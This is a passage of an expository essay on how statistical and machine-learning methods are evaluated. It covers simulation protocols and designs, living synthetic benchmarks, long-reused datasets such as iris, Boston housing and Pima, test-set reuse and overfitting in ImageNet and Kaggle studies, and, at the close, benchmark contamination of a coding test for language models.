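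Researchers can rarely foresee every problem, so Pawel and colleagues suggest running a small pilot study and disclosing what changed because of it. Chipman and Bingham did this when comparing the lasso and the random forest. They had planned samples of 1,000 and 10,000, found in a pilot that both were too large to show meaningful differences, and switched to 250 and 1,000. This resembles the first change in the AINET experiment, where researchers also altered the data until a difference appeared. But Chipman and Bingham had not invented either method, and they told readers about the change.

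Pawel and colleagues also recommend analysing the results with the names of the methods shuffled, a form of blinding that particle physicists use. The analyst can then fix errors and choose how to present the results without knowing which choices help her own method. In a study of methods for genetic data, one group simulated the data and another analysed them. Working with people who know the competing methods well also helps.

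A protocol is easier to get around in simulation than in medicine. A drug company cannot secretly run a large trial before registering it, but a researcher can easily run a simulation first and write the protocol afterward. Pawel and colleagues admit that protocols cannot prevent this, and that it is unclear whether the benefits seen in other fields will carry over to simulations. They still support protocols because an honest team's protocol lets readers tell planned comparisons from later ones.

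### Treating a simulation as an experiment

A protocol helps little if the planned conditions are badly chosen. Statisticians teach other scientists how to choose conditions, and in 1975 Hoaglin and Andrews urged statisticians to apply the same principles to their own simulations. A 1984 survey suggested that most had ignored the advice. Harwell, Kohli and Peralta-Torres (2018) repeated the survey with newer studies in *A Survey of Reporting Practices of Computer Simulation Studies in Statistical Research*. Bartoš and colleagues cite it among reviews that have found problems with how simulations are designed, run and reported almost since researchers began using them.

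Chipman and Bingham complain in particular that statisticians often present their simulations in large tables and summarise them by eye. Their example is a 2011 study of four tests for the mean of a skewed distribution, where some measurements were too small for the instrument to record. The researchers varied the method, the sample size, the share of unrecorded values, the spread of the data, and whether the test looked for a difference in one direction, the other or both. They used 1,000 simulated datasets for each of the 432 combinations. Morris and colleagues generally prefer testing every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design, to changing one factor at a time, because it shows whether one factor changes the effect of another.

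Chipman and Bingham analysed the 432 results as they would a laboratory experiment, using an analysis of variance, which measures how much each factor and each combination of factors contributes to the differences. They set one test aside because it gave false alarms in up to 21% of datasets instead of 5%. The other three had false-alarm rates close to 5% on average, but one of them gave false alarms in just over 6% of tests in one direction and well under 4% in the other.

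They also reached the same main conclusions with 72 combinations instead of 324, using only the highest and lowest values of each numerical factor and only the three better tests. However, they chose those 72 after seeing the results of the full study.

Their comparison of the lasso and the random forest also used a fractional factorial design to reduce the computation. It had seven factors with two values each, which makes 128 combinations, and they ran 32. To choose these, they coded each factor's two values as −1 and +1. They kept the combinations in which the codes for sample size, number of variables, number of real effects and amount of noise multiplied to +1. They also required that the codes for number of variables, number of real effects, size of effects and correlation multiplied to +1. Each requirement halves the number of combinations, which leaves 32.

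Using 32 runs instead of the full 128 makes some effects impossible to tell apart. For example, the 32 runs could not show whether sample size mattered more when there were many variables or noise mattered more when there were many real effects. Chipman and Bingham chose their rules so that the comparison between the two methods mostly avoided this problem, and the full set of 128 led to effectively the same conclusions. When methods take a lot of computation, a design like this lets a researcher vary seven things in the number of runs that would otherwise cover only five.

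Harwell, Kohli and Peralta (2017) recommend another option, the Latin hypercube, in *Experimental Design and Data Analysis in Computer Simulation Studies*. It spreads the simulated conditions evenly over the whole range of every factor instead of using two or three fixed values, which should make the results easier to generalise. For studies that vary one factor at a time, Morris and colleagues suggest a check that needs only one extra condition. The researcher uses her results to predict what will happen when two factors take extreme values together, runs that condition, and investigates further if the prediction fails.

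### Looking for conditions where the method fails

Efficient designs cover only the factors the researcher includes, and she may leave out one that would make her method perform poorly. Fan and Li's simulation of SCAD, for example, left out the small nonzero coefficients that Leeb and Pötscher later used to show its weakness.

Pawel and colleagues therefore want reviewers to ask for conditions in which a new method should do worse than its competitors or fail entirely. Theory is a good guide to finding these conditions. If a proof assumes independent patients, the researcher can simulate patients who share doctors. If the method assumes a straight-line relationship, the researcher can simulate increasingly curved ones. The extreme conditions need not be realistic, because their purpose is to show how and when the method fails.

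Bartoš and colleagues suggest how an analyst can use such results to choose a method. She can see some features of her dataset, such as the number of patients and the share of missing values, but not others, such as why the values are missing. She can look up the simulated conditions that match her data on the visible features, then check how much each method's performance changes across the hidden ones. A method that does well only when values are missing by pure chance would be a risky choice, and one that is never the best but always adequate may be safer.

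### Using other people's data-generating processes

Researchers have less room to favour their own method if someone else has already chosen the test conditions. Hong and Reed (2021), in *Using Monte Carlo experiments to select meta‐analytic estimators*, provided such conditions for meta-analysis. In most fields of science, journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so a meta-analysis of published studies tends to exaggerate the effect. Statisticians have invented many corrections, but earlier simulations gave conflicting answers about which works best, partly because each used its own data-generating processes. Hong and Reed reproduced the processes from four of these papers and ran 11 estimators on all of them. They shared the simulated data, and a later team used it to test a new method.

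Bartoš and colleagues want to make this the normal way of working. Their proposal, which they published in 2025 and revised in October 2026, is for living synthetic benchmarks. "Synthetic" means that the data are simulated, and "living" that the benchmark keeps growing. It would work as follows:

1. A group collects the methods, data-generating processes and performance measures that a field has already published, and runs every method on every process.
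2. It puts the simulated datasets and all the results online.
3. An inventor runs her new method on the stored datasets and adds her results. She does not have to rerun her competitors' methods or guess at their best settings.
4. Researchers who think that the benchmark lacks an important situation contribute a new data-generating process, as a piece of research in its own right, and run the existing methods on it.

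Inventors could still run their own simulations to check that a method works at all. The benchmark would provide the comparison with other methods.

Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype for the same problem, publication bias. They count 25 major simulation studies of it since 1984, which together have more than 26,000 citations. The prototype uses the four sets of data-generating processes that Hong and Reed had collected. The team repeated the simulations and got false-alarm rates close to the earlier ones. They also added two newer methods of correcting for the bias and several performance measures.

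One of the new corrections, p-uniform\*, performed consistently alongside similar methods on two of the four sets. On the other two it was erratic, apparently because some simulated meta-analyses contained few or no non-significant studies, which it needs to estimate the bias. Its developers had already noted this weakness, but a paper that simulated only data like the first two sets would not have revealed it.

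The prototype also suggests that a shared benchmark does not remove every conflict of interest. The added measures include the positive likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a test detects real effects divided by the rate at which it reports effects that don't exist. Only RoBMA did well on it. Bartoš, who discloses that he co-invented RoBMA, points out that other researchers developed all the data-generating processes. The measure is sensible, but his team chose to add it, and a group with no method in the comparison would be better placed to make such choices.

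Other difficulties would grow with the benchmark. A website that ranks methods has to average over the conditions that contributors have added. If every condition counts equally, adding a process with hundreds of conditions can move the ranking, and if every set of conditions counts equally, adding several similar sets can do the same. Inventors may also tune their methods to the stored datasets. Somebody must pay for the computing and check new entries, and a field needs some existing methods and simulations before it can start a benchmark.

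The most serious limit of a benchmark built from old simulations is that it inherits their assumptions. Hong and Reed quote an earlier team's warning that there is "no way of determining which conditions actually underlie real‐world data". Combining four research groups' guesses protects against one group's preferences, but not against an unrealistic assumption that all four made. Bartoš and colleagues say researchers should scrutinise the processes in their prototype and add newer ones, and they expect applications to real data to suggest what is missing.

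## Why the same datasets are used again and again

A simulation cannot show that real data behave as its author assumed, so most people who develop methods eventually need a real dataset. Many pick one that has been in the literature for decades.

### The stack loss data

In the 1960s the statistician K. A. Brownlee published a small table in a textbook, covering 21 days at a plant that oxidised ammonia to make nitric acid. For each day it gives the air flow (how fast the plant was running), the temperature of the cooling water, the concentration of the acid, and the stack loss, which is ten times the percentage of the ammonia that escaped unabsorbed. Statisticians have tried out regression methods on it ever since. By 1996 they had used it so often that Yadolah Dodge wrote a paper about it called "The guinea pig of multiple regression", which RDocumentation lists alongside the data. The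 table comes with the statistical language R and with the Python library statsmodels (*Stack loss data*).

The table suits research on robust regression, which tries to fit a line well even when a few cases don't belong with the rest. It is small enough to print in full, and some of its days look odd. The plant ran under almost identical conditions on the first two days but lost 4.2% of its ammonia on day 1 and 3.7% on day 2. Ordinary least squares, fitted to all 21 days, predicts a loss of 2.2% for the last day, when the plant lost only 1.5%.

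After decades of analysis, statisticians still disagree about which days are outliers. *Conditional Selective Inference for Robust Regression and Outlier Detection* (2021) shows that the answer depends heavily on the test. Its procedure picks out the days furthest from the fitted line and then tests each one. An ordinary test ignores this selection, so it flags too many days as outliers. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by a large number to allow for the selection, is very conservative. The paper's method calculates how the selection changes the p-values. Day 13, for example, has a p-value of 0.012 with the ordinary test, about 0.09 to 0.14 with the paper's method, and 1 with Bonferroni.

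Other analysts look for bad leverage points, which are days with unusual operating conditions and a loss that doesn't fit the pattern of the other days. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) compares its own index for these points with earlier ones. The manuals for the commercial package SAS contain two more analyses, in *The ROBUSTREG Procedure* and *Robust Regression Examples*.

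| Analysis | Days it singles out |
|---|---|
| Robust fit in the ROBUSTREG manual | 4, 21 |
| Test with Bonferroni correction (2021) | 4, 21 |
| Test that allows for the choice of days (2021) | 1, 3, 4, 21 |
| The other SAS manual | 1, 3, 4, 21 |
| Ordinary test (2021) | 1, 3, 4, 13, 21 |
| Bad leverage points, 2016 index | 1, 2, 3, 21 |
| Bad leverage points, Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 21 |

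The rows are not strictly comparable, because a day can be an outlier without having unusual operating conditions. The second SAS manual classifies day 4 as this kind of outlier and places day 2 very close to the line between good and bad leverage points. The order of the data may explain why the outlier tests always catch days 4 and 21. If the data are in date order, the air flow changed most on those two days, falling from 75 to 62 on day 4 and rising from 56 to 70 on day 21, and the plant may not have settled down yet. No regression method could confirm this, but someone who worked at the plant might have been able to.

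Most researchers instead follow a convention about which days are outliers. *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal* (2017) gives days 1, 3, 4 and 21 as the general consensus, and some papers use this consensus as a substitute for ground truth. *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood* (2013) compares its new robust estimator with five others on these data. Since nobody knows the true model, the paper treats the other 17 days as "good data". It fits each estimator once to those 17 days and once to all 21, and both times measures the estimator's typical error on the 17.

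With all 21 days, the error of least squares rises from 1.10 to 1.92, while the new estimator's rises from 1.10 to only 1.16. MM, an established robust estimator, does slightly better at 1.10, though it is a little worse than least squares on the clean data. The comparison is reasonable if the consensus on the outliers is right, but it favors estimators that ignore the same four days as earlier ones did. If only days 4 and 21 are outliers, days 1 and 3 belong in the clean data, and the scores would change.

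### Iris, Boston housing, Pima diabetes and two mislabelled files

The iris data are older still. The botanist Edgar Anderson measured the length and width of the sepals and petals of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and R. A. Fisher used the measurements in 1936 to illustrate a way of telling the species apart. Two of the species came from one pasture, where one person picked and measured them on the same day with the same instrument. This made the data tidy, but they contain little of the variation between places and observers that a botanist would meet in practice.

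Even a table of 150 rows can exist in several versions. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers discovered, after years of use, that widely used copies of the iris data differ in the 35th, 38th and 90th flowers. In one copy, the 90th flower has a petal length of 5 centimetres instead of 4. Accuracies from different papers are therefore not necessarily comparable. These discrepancies are small, but methods also differ little in accuracy on iris, where misclassifying one more flower lowers accuracy by two-thirds of a percentage point.

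The Boston housing data began as part of an economic study. In 1978 David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld wanted to know how much people would pay for cleaner air, so they related house prices in 506 census tracts to air pollution and a dozen other variables. Later users mostly ignored the question about air and kept the table as an exercise in predicting house prices. One of its columns is

$$B = 1000\,(b-0.63)^2,$$

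where b is the share of a tract's residents who are Black. If the model gives this column a positive coefficient, predicted prices are lowest where b is 63% and rise as a tract becomes more segregated in either direction. The formula also hides the original figures, since tracts with b at 26% and at 100% both get a B of 136.9. The popular Python library scikit-learn included the data for years, so many students met this column in their first exercise. The library's maintainers added a warning in 2021 that explained the racial assumption, and they removed the dataset at the end of 2022.

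The Pima diabetes data describe 768 women of Pima heritage who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. A US government institute had been examining people in this community since 1965 because diabetes was unusually common there. In 1988 researchers used the women's records to test how well an early learning algorithm could predict who would develop diabetes within five years. The table then became a standard test for methods that sort cases into two classes. It contains some impossible values, including an insulin level of 0 for 374 women and a blood pressure of 0 for 35, presumably because nobody had taken those measurements.

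Some researchers drop the rows with these zeros and others keep them, which may partly explain why Intharah and colleagues found that papers on SMOTE variously give the size of the Pima dataset as 768, 769, 635 or 590. The University of California, Irvine (UCI), whose repository made the data famous, has since withdrawn the dataset because of permission restrictions, but copies are easy to find elsewhere.

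Longjohn and colleagues report that researchers often keep using datasets after their creators have withdrawn them, including in peer-reviewed papers. Creators have no standard way of announcing a withdrawal, and some give no reason for it.

Two other files in the UCI repository contain errors that went unnoticed for a long time. The BUPA liver data hold five blood-test results for each person and the number of alcoholic drinks the person has per day. The data's creators wanted researchers to predict the drinking from the blood tests. The creators added a last column only to mark which rows are for training and which for testing, but the documentation did not explain this clearly. In many highly cited papers, researchers mistook that column for the diagnosis and trained their methods to predict it.

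The German credit data record whether a bank's customers were good or bad credit risks. Machine-learning researchers have widely used the 1994 version, whose documentation mixes up the codes of eight variables. For example, it describes renters as owners and owners as living rent-free. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the original papers and donated a corrected version in 2019.

Both datasets are among the two-class problems that Intharah and colleagues could check in their November 2026 review. They looked at the five nearest neighbours of every case in the rarer class to see how mixed the classes were. In BUPA, 79% of these cases were borderline or surrounded by the other class. This is not surprising if the class column marks which cases are for training and which are for testing, since there is no reason to expect people with similar blood tests to have the same marker.

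### How concentrated the habit is

In older surveys, Boulesteix and colleagues found a median of five datasets per paper, and Liao and colleagues found an average of 4.1 across 103 papers. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues examined 26,691 machine-learning papers and found that researchers working on the same task increasingly relied on the same few datasets.

Intharah and colleagues give a more recent and much more detailed picture, though only for research on SMOTE and related methods. They counted 1,756 uses of datasets in 73 papers, or about 24 per paper. After matching different spellings of the same name, they were left with 775 datasets. Of these, 552 appear in only one paper, but that doesn't rule out the field relying on a few favourites.

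Many of the 775, however, come from the same original sources. The yeast data, for instance, sort proteins into several classes by their location in a yeast cell. A researcher who needs a two-class problem can set one class against another, or against several others combined, and each choice gives a new dataset with its own name. The repository KEEL offers dozens of such versions, and the papers use at least 14 that come from yeast. Two of these have the same 51 proteins as their rare class and differ only in the other class.

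Intharah and colleagues therefore grouped the versions into source families, each of which holds all the datasets cut from one original. This left 491 families, and just 41 of them account for half of all the uses:

| Source | Papers that use the dataset itself | Papers that use any dataset from its family |
|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 29 of 73 | 42 of 73 |
| yeast | 22 of 73 | 39 of 73 |
| glass | 19 of 73 | 35 of 73 |

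Ecoli is a similar table of proteins from a bacterium, and glass contains chemical measurements of glass fragments. They became standard tests for methods that people now use on medical records and many other kinds of data.

The popular datasets also tend to be small. Among the datasets whose size the papers report, half have at most 800 cases and half have at most nine variables. No dataset that is always reported with 10,000 cases or more appears in more than nine papers. A researcher testing a method on large tables will therefore find few earlier results for comparison.

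A systematic search by Intharah and colleagues found 2,321 records since 2021 that propose a method of this kind. Their hand-picked collection contains only 15 SMOTE variants from those years, so the exact shares could differ in the wider literature.

### The cost of new data

Suppose the statistician with the blood-pressure method wanted a new dataset for her next paper. According to Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, she would have to agree with the hospital on what the data are for, choose what to record and from whom, have an ethics committee review her plans, collect and clean the records, check their quality, and then store and maintain them. An early mistake can ruin the later work. For example, she cannot use patients' answers if she forgets to ask their permission.

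The number of patients she needs also grows quickly. If she wants at least 100 patients for each combination of sex, four age groups and three levels of education, she has 24 groups to fill and needs at least 2,400 patients. Egele and colleagues recommend looking for existing public data first, because reuse can save considerable resources.

A new dataset also brings arguments about its quality. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs long used to test image recognition. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a team's attempt to build a second version by following the original steps, even using photographs from the same period. The new collection had different statistical properties, mostly because of how the team combined several annotators' votes into one label. Researchers who test a method on new data can expect questions about decisions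 like this. Nobody asks them about ecoli or iris, although the example of the German credit data suggests that people should.

Paullada and colleagues also describe how machine-learning researchers came to see careful human annotation as too slow and expensive, and turned to huge collections from the web and to paid workers without expertise. This produced new datasets, some very large. But hospital records are not on the web, and labeling them requires medical knowledge.

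### Ready-made repositories

Finding an old dataset, by contrast, takes minutes. The UCI repository began as a small collection of data for testing learning algorithms, and researchers now also use Kaggle, OpenML and Hugging Face. Longjohn and colleagues, who include curators of the UCI repository, point out that people search these sites differently from the archives of a scientific field. A biologist looks for data that bear on her question, while someone with a new classification method looks for tables of the right shape with a column to predict, and the UCI site lets users filter for such tables.

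Repositories have influenced how researchers in the SMOTE papers obtained their two-class problems. Before 2005, researchers had modified 58% of the datasets themselves, for example by merging classes, compared with only 5% in 2025 and 2026. None of the earlier papers used two-class versions prepared by a repository, but since 2015 these have made up between 27% and 37% of the datasets. With as few as five papers per period, these figures are rough, but the change is large.

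This change is partly an improvement. The name of a KEEL file shows which classes it contains, but when an author chooses her own classes and writes only "yeast", readers cannot tell which ones she used. In 109 of the 347 cases where authors had modified a dataset, Intharah and colleagues could not find all the information needed to repeat the modification. Ready-made files solve this problem, but they also lead researchers to the same few sources.

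Software influences other choices too. Before 2010, 64% of the SMOTE studies used a decision tree called C4.5, which is the default in the older programs Weka and KEEL. Researchers then moved to Python, where scikit-learn offers a different tree, CART, instead of C4.5. Since 2021, only 21% of the studies have used C4.5, and half have used CART. If researchers choose learning algorithms because they are at hand, they probably choose datasets the same way.

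### Copied baseline scores

Researchers also reuse datasets because earlier papers have already published rival methods' scores on them. A typical recent study of SMOTE-like methods compares seven rivals on 23 datasets with three learning algorithms, which makes 483 combinations for the rivals alone. If the study uses ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine-tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, ten times over, the rivals require 4,830 trained models. Some of them may also have no public code. A researcher can copy the rivals' scores from an earlier paper instead, but only for the datasets in that paper.

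Intharah and colleagues found several authors who had taken baseline scores from earlier papers. The QC-SMOTE paper takes its baseline numbers from an earlier paper. In the EMDO paper, six columns of results match those in an earlier paper by a different group on all nine datasets the two papers share. The EMDO paper mentions that it uses the same datasets but not that it copied the scores.

Copying rivals' best published results saves time, and an author who does so can't be accused of tuning the rival methods badly. But the comparison is fair only if the data and the testing procedure are the same, and in this literature they often are not. Of the 192 datasets whose size at least two papers give, 90 appear in more than one size. Nine papers modify a dataset called vehicle, and together they report seven different combinations of its total size and the size of its rare class. Copying can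 also spread mistakes. Two papers on related methods give the same imbalance ratio for vehicle, 1.17, which no definition of the ratio produces from the sizes of its classes.

### Reviewers, journals and careers

Authors also have to satisfy reviewers. Longjohn and colleagues write that using datasets already in the literature has become the default, and that reviewers give a lot of weight to whether a method has the best score so far. A method can only beat earlier scores on a dataset that other people have used, so an author who uses an unfamiliar dataset gives up the easiest way to impress reviewers. She may also have to explain why she left out the familiar ones.

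The evidence for this is indirect, because these surveys include no counts of what reviewers ask for. But authors often say they are following custom. Six of the 73 SMOTE papers either don't explain their choice of datasets or say only that the datasets are widely used. Of the 71 studies whose design Intharah and colleagues examined, 40 justify their performance measures as standard in the literature, and 22 justify their learning algorithms as well known.

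Researchers also reuse datasets because inventing methods is better rewarded than collecting data. A researcher can test a new method on existing data in a few weeks and publish a paper. Collecting a dataset can take years, and Longjohn and colleagues report that the machine-learning community has long undervalued such work as engineering. Conferences and journals have begun to change this. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, now has a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, and a new journal publishes research centred on data.

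Datasets are also reused because there are so many new methods. For SMOTE and its relatives, the 2,321 records since 2021 amount to more than one new method a day. Each has to be tested on some dataset, and hardly any comes with a new one that other people will adopt. The most popular datasets would therefore keep getting more popular even if every author chose sensibly.

### The case for reuse

Reusing datasets is still useful. If two methods are tested on the same cases with the same correct answers, a difference in their scores can't come from one of them having had easier data. A reader who doubts a result can download the data and run the method herself. Longjohn and colleagues add that a familiar dataset is a useful check while a method is still being developed. For example, if a new classifier gets a third of the flowers in the Iris dataset wrong, its code probably contains a mistake.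 They also describe testing on a familiar dataset as a sensible first step before a test in an expensive or dangerous setting.

The statistician David Donoho makes the strongest case for sharing data in his 2017 essay *50 Years of Data Science*. He credits much of the success of machine learning to what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework. Competitors in this framework all use the same public training dataset, which includes the correct answers, to learn to predict those answers. A referee then runs each competitor's prediction rule on test data that the competitors cannot see and reports the score.

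The framework came out of a crisis in research on speech and language. In the 1960s critics persuaded American funders that work on machine translation and speech recognition was producing little that anyone could verify, and funding became scarce. The defence research agency DARPA returned to the field in the 1980s, but this time it made researchers compete on common data with an agreed measure. This let DARPA check whether it was paying for progress and helped researchers see which ideas worked. In Liberman's account, error rates on such tasks then fell by a similar percentage each year. Other things, above all computers, also improved over this period, so the framework doesn't explain all of the gains. But it let people with very different theories about language settle some of their disagreements by experiment.

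In a later essay, *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), Donoho argues that progress speeds up when researchers share their data and code and compete on common challenges. He calls the result frictionless reproducibility. Because the data and code are shared, a newcomer can rerun the best existing method within minutes, change one part of it, and see at once whether the score improves. In most sciences, rerunning someone else's experiment takes months, if it is possible at all.

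A field can reuse datasets constantly and still get few of these benefits, as research on SMOTE shows. Its datasets are public and well known, but each team makes its own splits, chooses its own measures and scores its own method. The 24 studies since 2021 use 21 different performance measures in 19 different combinations, and only half released their code. Of the 57 papers that use SMOTE as a baseline, 14 don't report both SMOTE's score and the new method's score on each dataset, so a reader can't compare the two methods dataset by dataset. Although most of these papers use versions of the ecoli, yeast and glass datasets, a reader can rarely compare the results of two papers.

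## How a much-used dataset loses its value as evidence

Better habits would fix much of what makes papers on SMOTE hard to compare. Suppose that every team working with the hospital's published records uses the same 300 test patients and measures the same error rate. Their results can then be compared fairly, but as hundreds of teams work with those 300 patients, a good score on them becomes weaker evidence that a method will do well on other patients. This happens partly through luck, and partly because of what people know about the data, mistakes in it, and its age.

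### The luck of the best score

Imagine that 50 teams each build a classifier, and that all 50 classifiers would be right about exactly 80% of patients in the long run. Each team tests its classifier on its own random sample of 100 patients, and everyone remembers the highest score. The standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about

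$$0.80 + 2.25\times 0.04 = 0.89.$$

The normal curve is an approximation here, and the exact answer is 88.5%. The winning classifier appears to make little more than half as many mistakes as it really does. With 10,000 patients in each sample, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the expected best score to about 81%. The number of teams matters much less than the number of patients, since having 1,000 teams instead of 50 raises the factor of 2.25 only to 3.24.

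Real teams usually score their methods on the same cases, and this reduces the winner's luck. Some patients are hard for every classifier, so part of the error in each score comes from how hard this particular set of patients happens to be. That part moves all 50 scores up or down together and gives nobody an advantage. If any two scores have correlation ρ, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance is private to each classifier, and the expected best score becomes

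$$p + 2.25\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where p is the true accuracy and σ the standard error of one score.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs to measure how similar real classifiers are. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, against the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.6, which the table applies to the 50 equally good classifiers.

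| Test cases | Expected excess of the best score, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 300 | 5.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 800 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

If 50 equally good methods were tested on the hospital's 300 test patients, the best score would be about 3 points too high through luck alone. That is as large as the lead the statistician's new method had over logistic regression.

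Large test sets are much safer to reuse. ImageNet researchers usually score their classifiers on 50,000 photographs. Mania and colleagues calculate that people could score 257,397 classifiers on a set of that size and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between classifiers raises that number about fourfold.

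### Learning from the leaderboard

These calculations assume that nobody looks at earlier scores before building the next classifier, but in practice researchers do. A team tries a change, keeps it if the test score goes up, and then tries another. The test cases gradually influence the method, even though the team never trains on them.

In the worst case this is far more harmful than luck. Mania and colleagues give the two rates. For k classifiers chosen in advance and n test cases, the errors in the scores are on the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, they can reach √(k/n). A cheat could get there without knowing anything about the problem:

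1. She makes 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers for 10,000 test cases, submits them all, and notes the scores.
2. Whenever a list scores below 50%, she reverses all its answers.
3. For each case, she lets the 1,000 lists vote, and submits the majority's answer.

After the reversals, each list beats 50% by only about 0.4 points on average. But these small advantages accumulate when the lists vote, and the combined list scores about 60%. Its true accuracy on new cases is still 50%. If she had picked the best single list, she would have scored about 51.6%.

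Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt studied this problem for online competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). They point out that much of the standard theory does not apply, because the organisers do not know which algorithms people will use or how many entries will arrive. Their remedy is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. The cheat would then learn almost nothing from her random lists, because hardly any of them would set a record. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers may unintentionally follow a similar rule by building only on the current record holder.

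### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Theory therefore allows for anything from trivial to ruinous damage, and researchers have had to measure it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured it on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. People had competed on both for almost ten years. The team followed the original steps for building each dataset as closely as it could, and made new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. It then ran a decade's worth of classifiers on them.

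"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing classifiers on new test sets, collected by closely following the methods used for the original ones. Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equal to about five years of progress. The order of the classifiers hardly changed.

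| Classifier | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older technique) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best classifier | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, fourth best | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

To find out why the scores fell, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write A for accuracy, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the populations of images from which they come. Then

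$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

The term A_S − A_D is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which years of test set reuse have inflated the old score. The term A_D − A_D′ is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder. The remaining term is sampling error, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images.

Later classifiers lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. Each extra point on the old test set came with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If reuse were the main cause of the losses, later classifiers should have lost more, because their inventors had more old scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were probably slightly harder.

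A further experiment on ImageNet supports them. The team had paid at least ten online workers per image to say whether it showed the intended object. They built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, differing only in how many workers had to agree. In the set where an average of 73% of workers had picked each image, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. The level of agreement required, a detail few users of ImageNet would think about, changed the scores by 14 points, about as much as scores vary among all the neural networks built after AlexNet.

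The experiment cannot rule out every effect of reuse. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the order and the slopes would look just as they do if reuse had inflated all the scores by the same amount. But the experiment did rule out the more worrying possibility that years of competition had produced no real progress.

### Kaggle, and why small tables are different

Records of prediction contests on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner test. Kaggle splits each contest's test cases into a public part, which supplies the scores competitors see while they work, and a private part, which decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two sets of scores in 120 contests. Because the split is normally random, harder images or different patients in one part can't explain a gap between the scores.

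They found very little inflation, even in contests with up to 35,000 entries. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, most average gaps lay between −2 and +2 points, spread evenly around zero. Five contests had larger gaps. One of them did not split its data randomly, and the others had very little test data. One contest had about 4,000 test cases, but all came from seven people, and another had only 90 public cases.

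Among the highest-scoring 10% of entries, however, the public score exceeded the private one by about a point in one of the four biggest contests. Large gaps also occurred more often than a purely random split would produce, especially among the best entries. Roelofs and colleagues interpret this as mild inflation that did not change the conclusions of the contests, and they suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a more recent study of the site's records, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, although with considerable variance.

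These results don't carry over to the datasets that statisticians and SMOTE researchers reuse. Half of the datasets in the SMOTE papers have at most 800 cases, less than a tenth of the suggested minimum. Kaggle contests last a few months and their answers are secret, whereas anyone has been able to download the ecoli and iris data, answers included, for decades. The iris dataset, with only 150 flowers, also has no private half to check results against. On datasets this small, the 2 or 3 points in the table of expected excesses are often larger than the advantage a paper reports for its new method.

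### What inventors already know about the data

The inventor of a method can also learn from a well-worn dataset without testing anything on it. She knows that the zeros in the Pima diabetes data are missing values, that one species of iris is easy to tell from the other two, and roughly what a good score is on each dataset. She will naturally choose default settings and a way of handling missing values that suit the data she knows. Keeping training and test cases strictly apart does not prevent this, and neither does adding test cases, because they would come from the same well-known source.

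In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand describes the problem of overfitting to a whole collection of datasets. He accepts that standard collections such as the UCI repository let people compare methods on equal terms, but argues that some methods will do well on a collection by chance, and that the problem gets worse as the collection becomes more popular. He cites earlier work that raised concerns about such comparisons, including a 1997 paper by the computer scientist Steven Salzberg on the pitfalls of comparing classifiers.

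Nobody has measured how much inventors' background knowledge of this kind adds to a score. The effect is easier to see in language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of public text that can include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination.

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can repair software. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. It writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

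The company first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that staff thought almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting named `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

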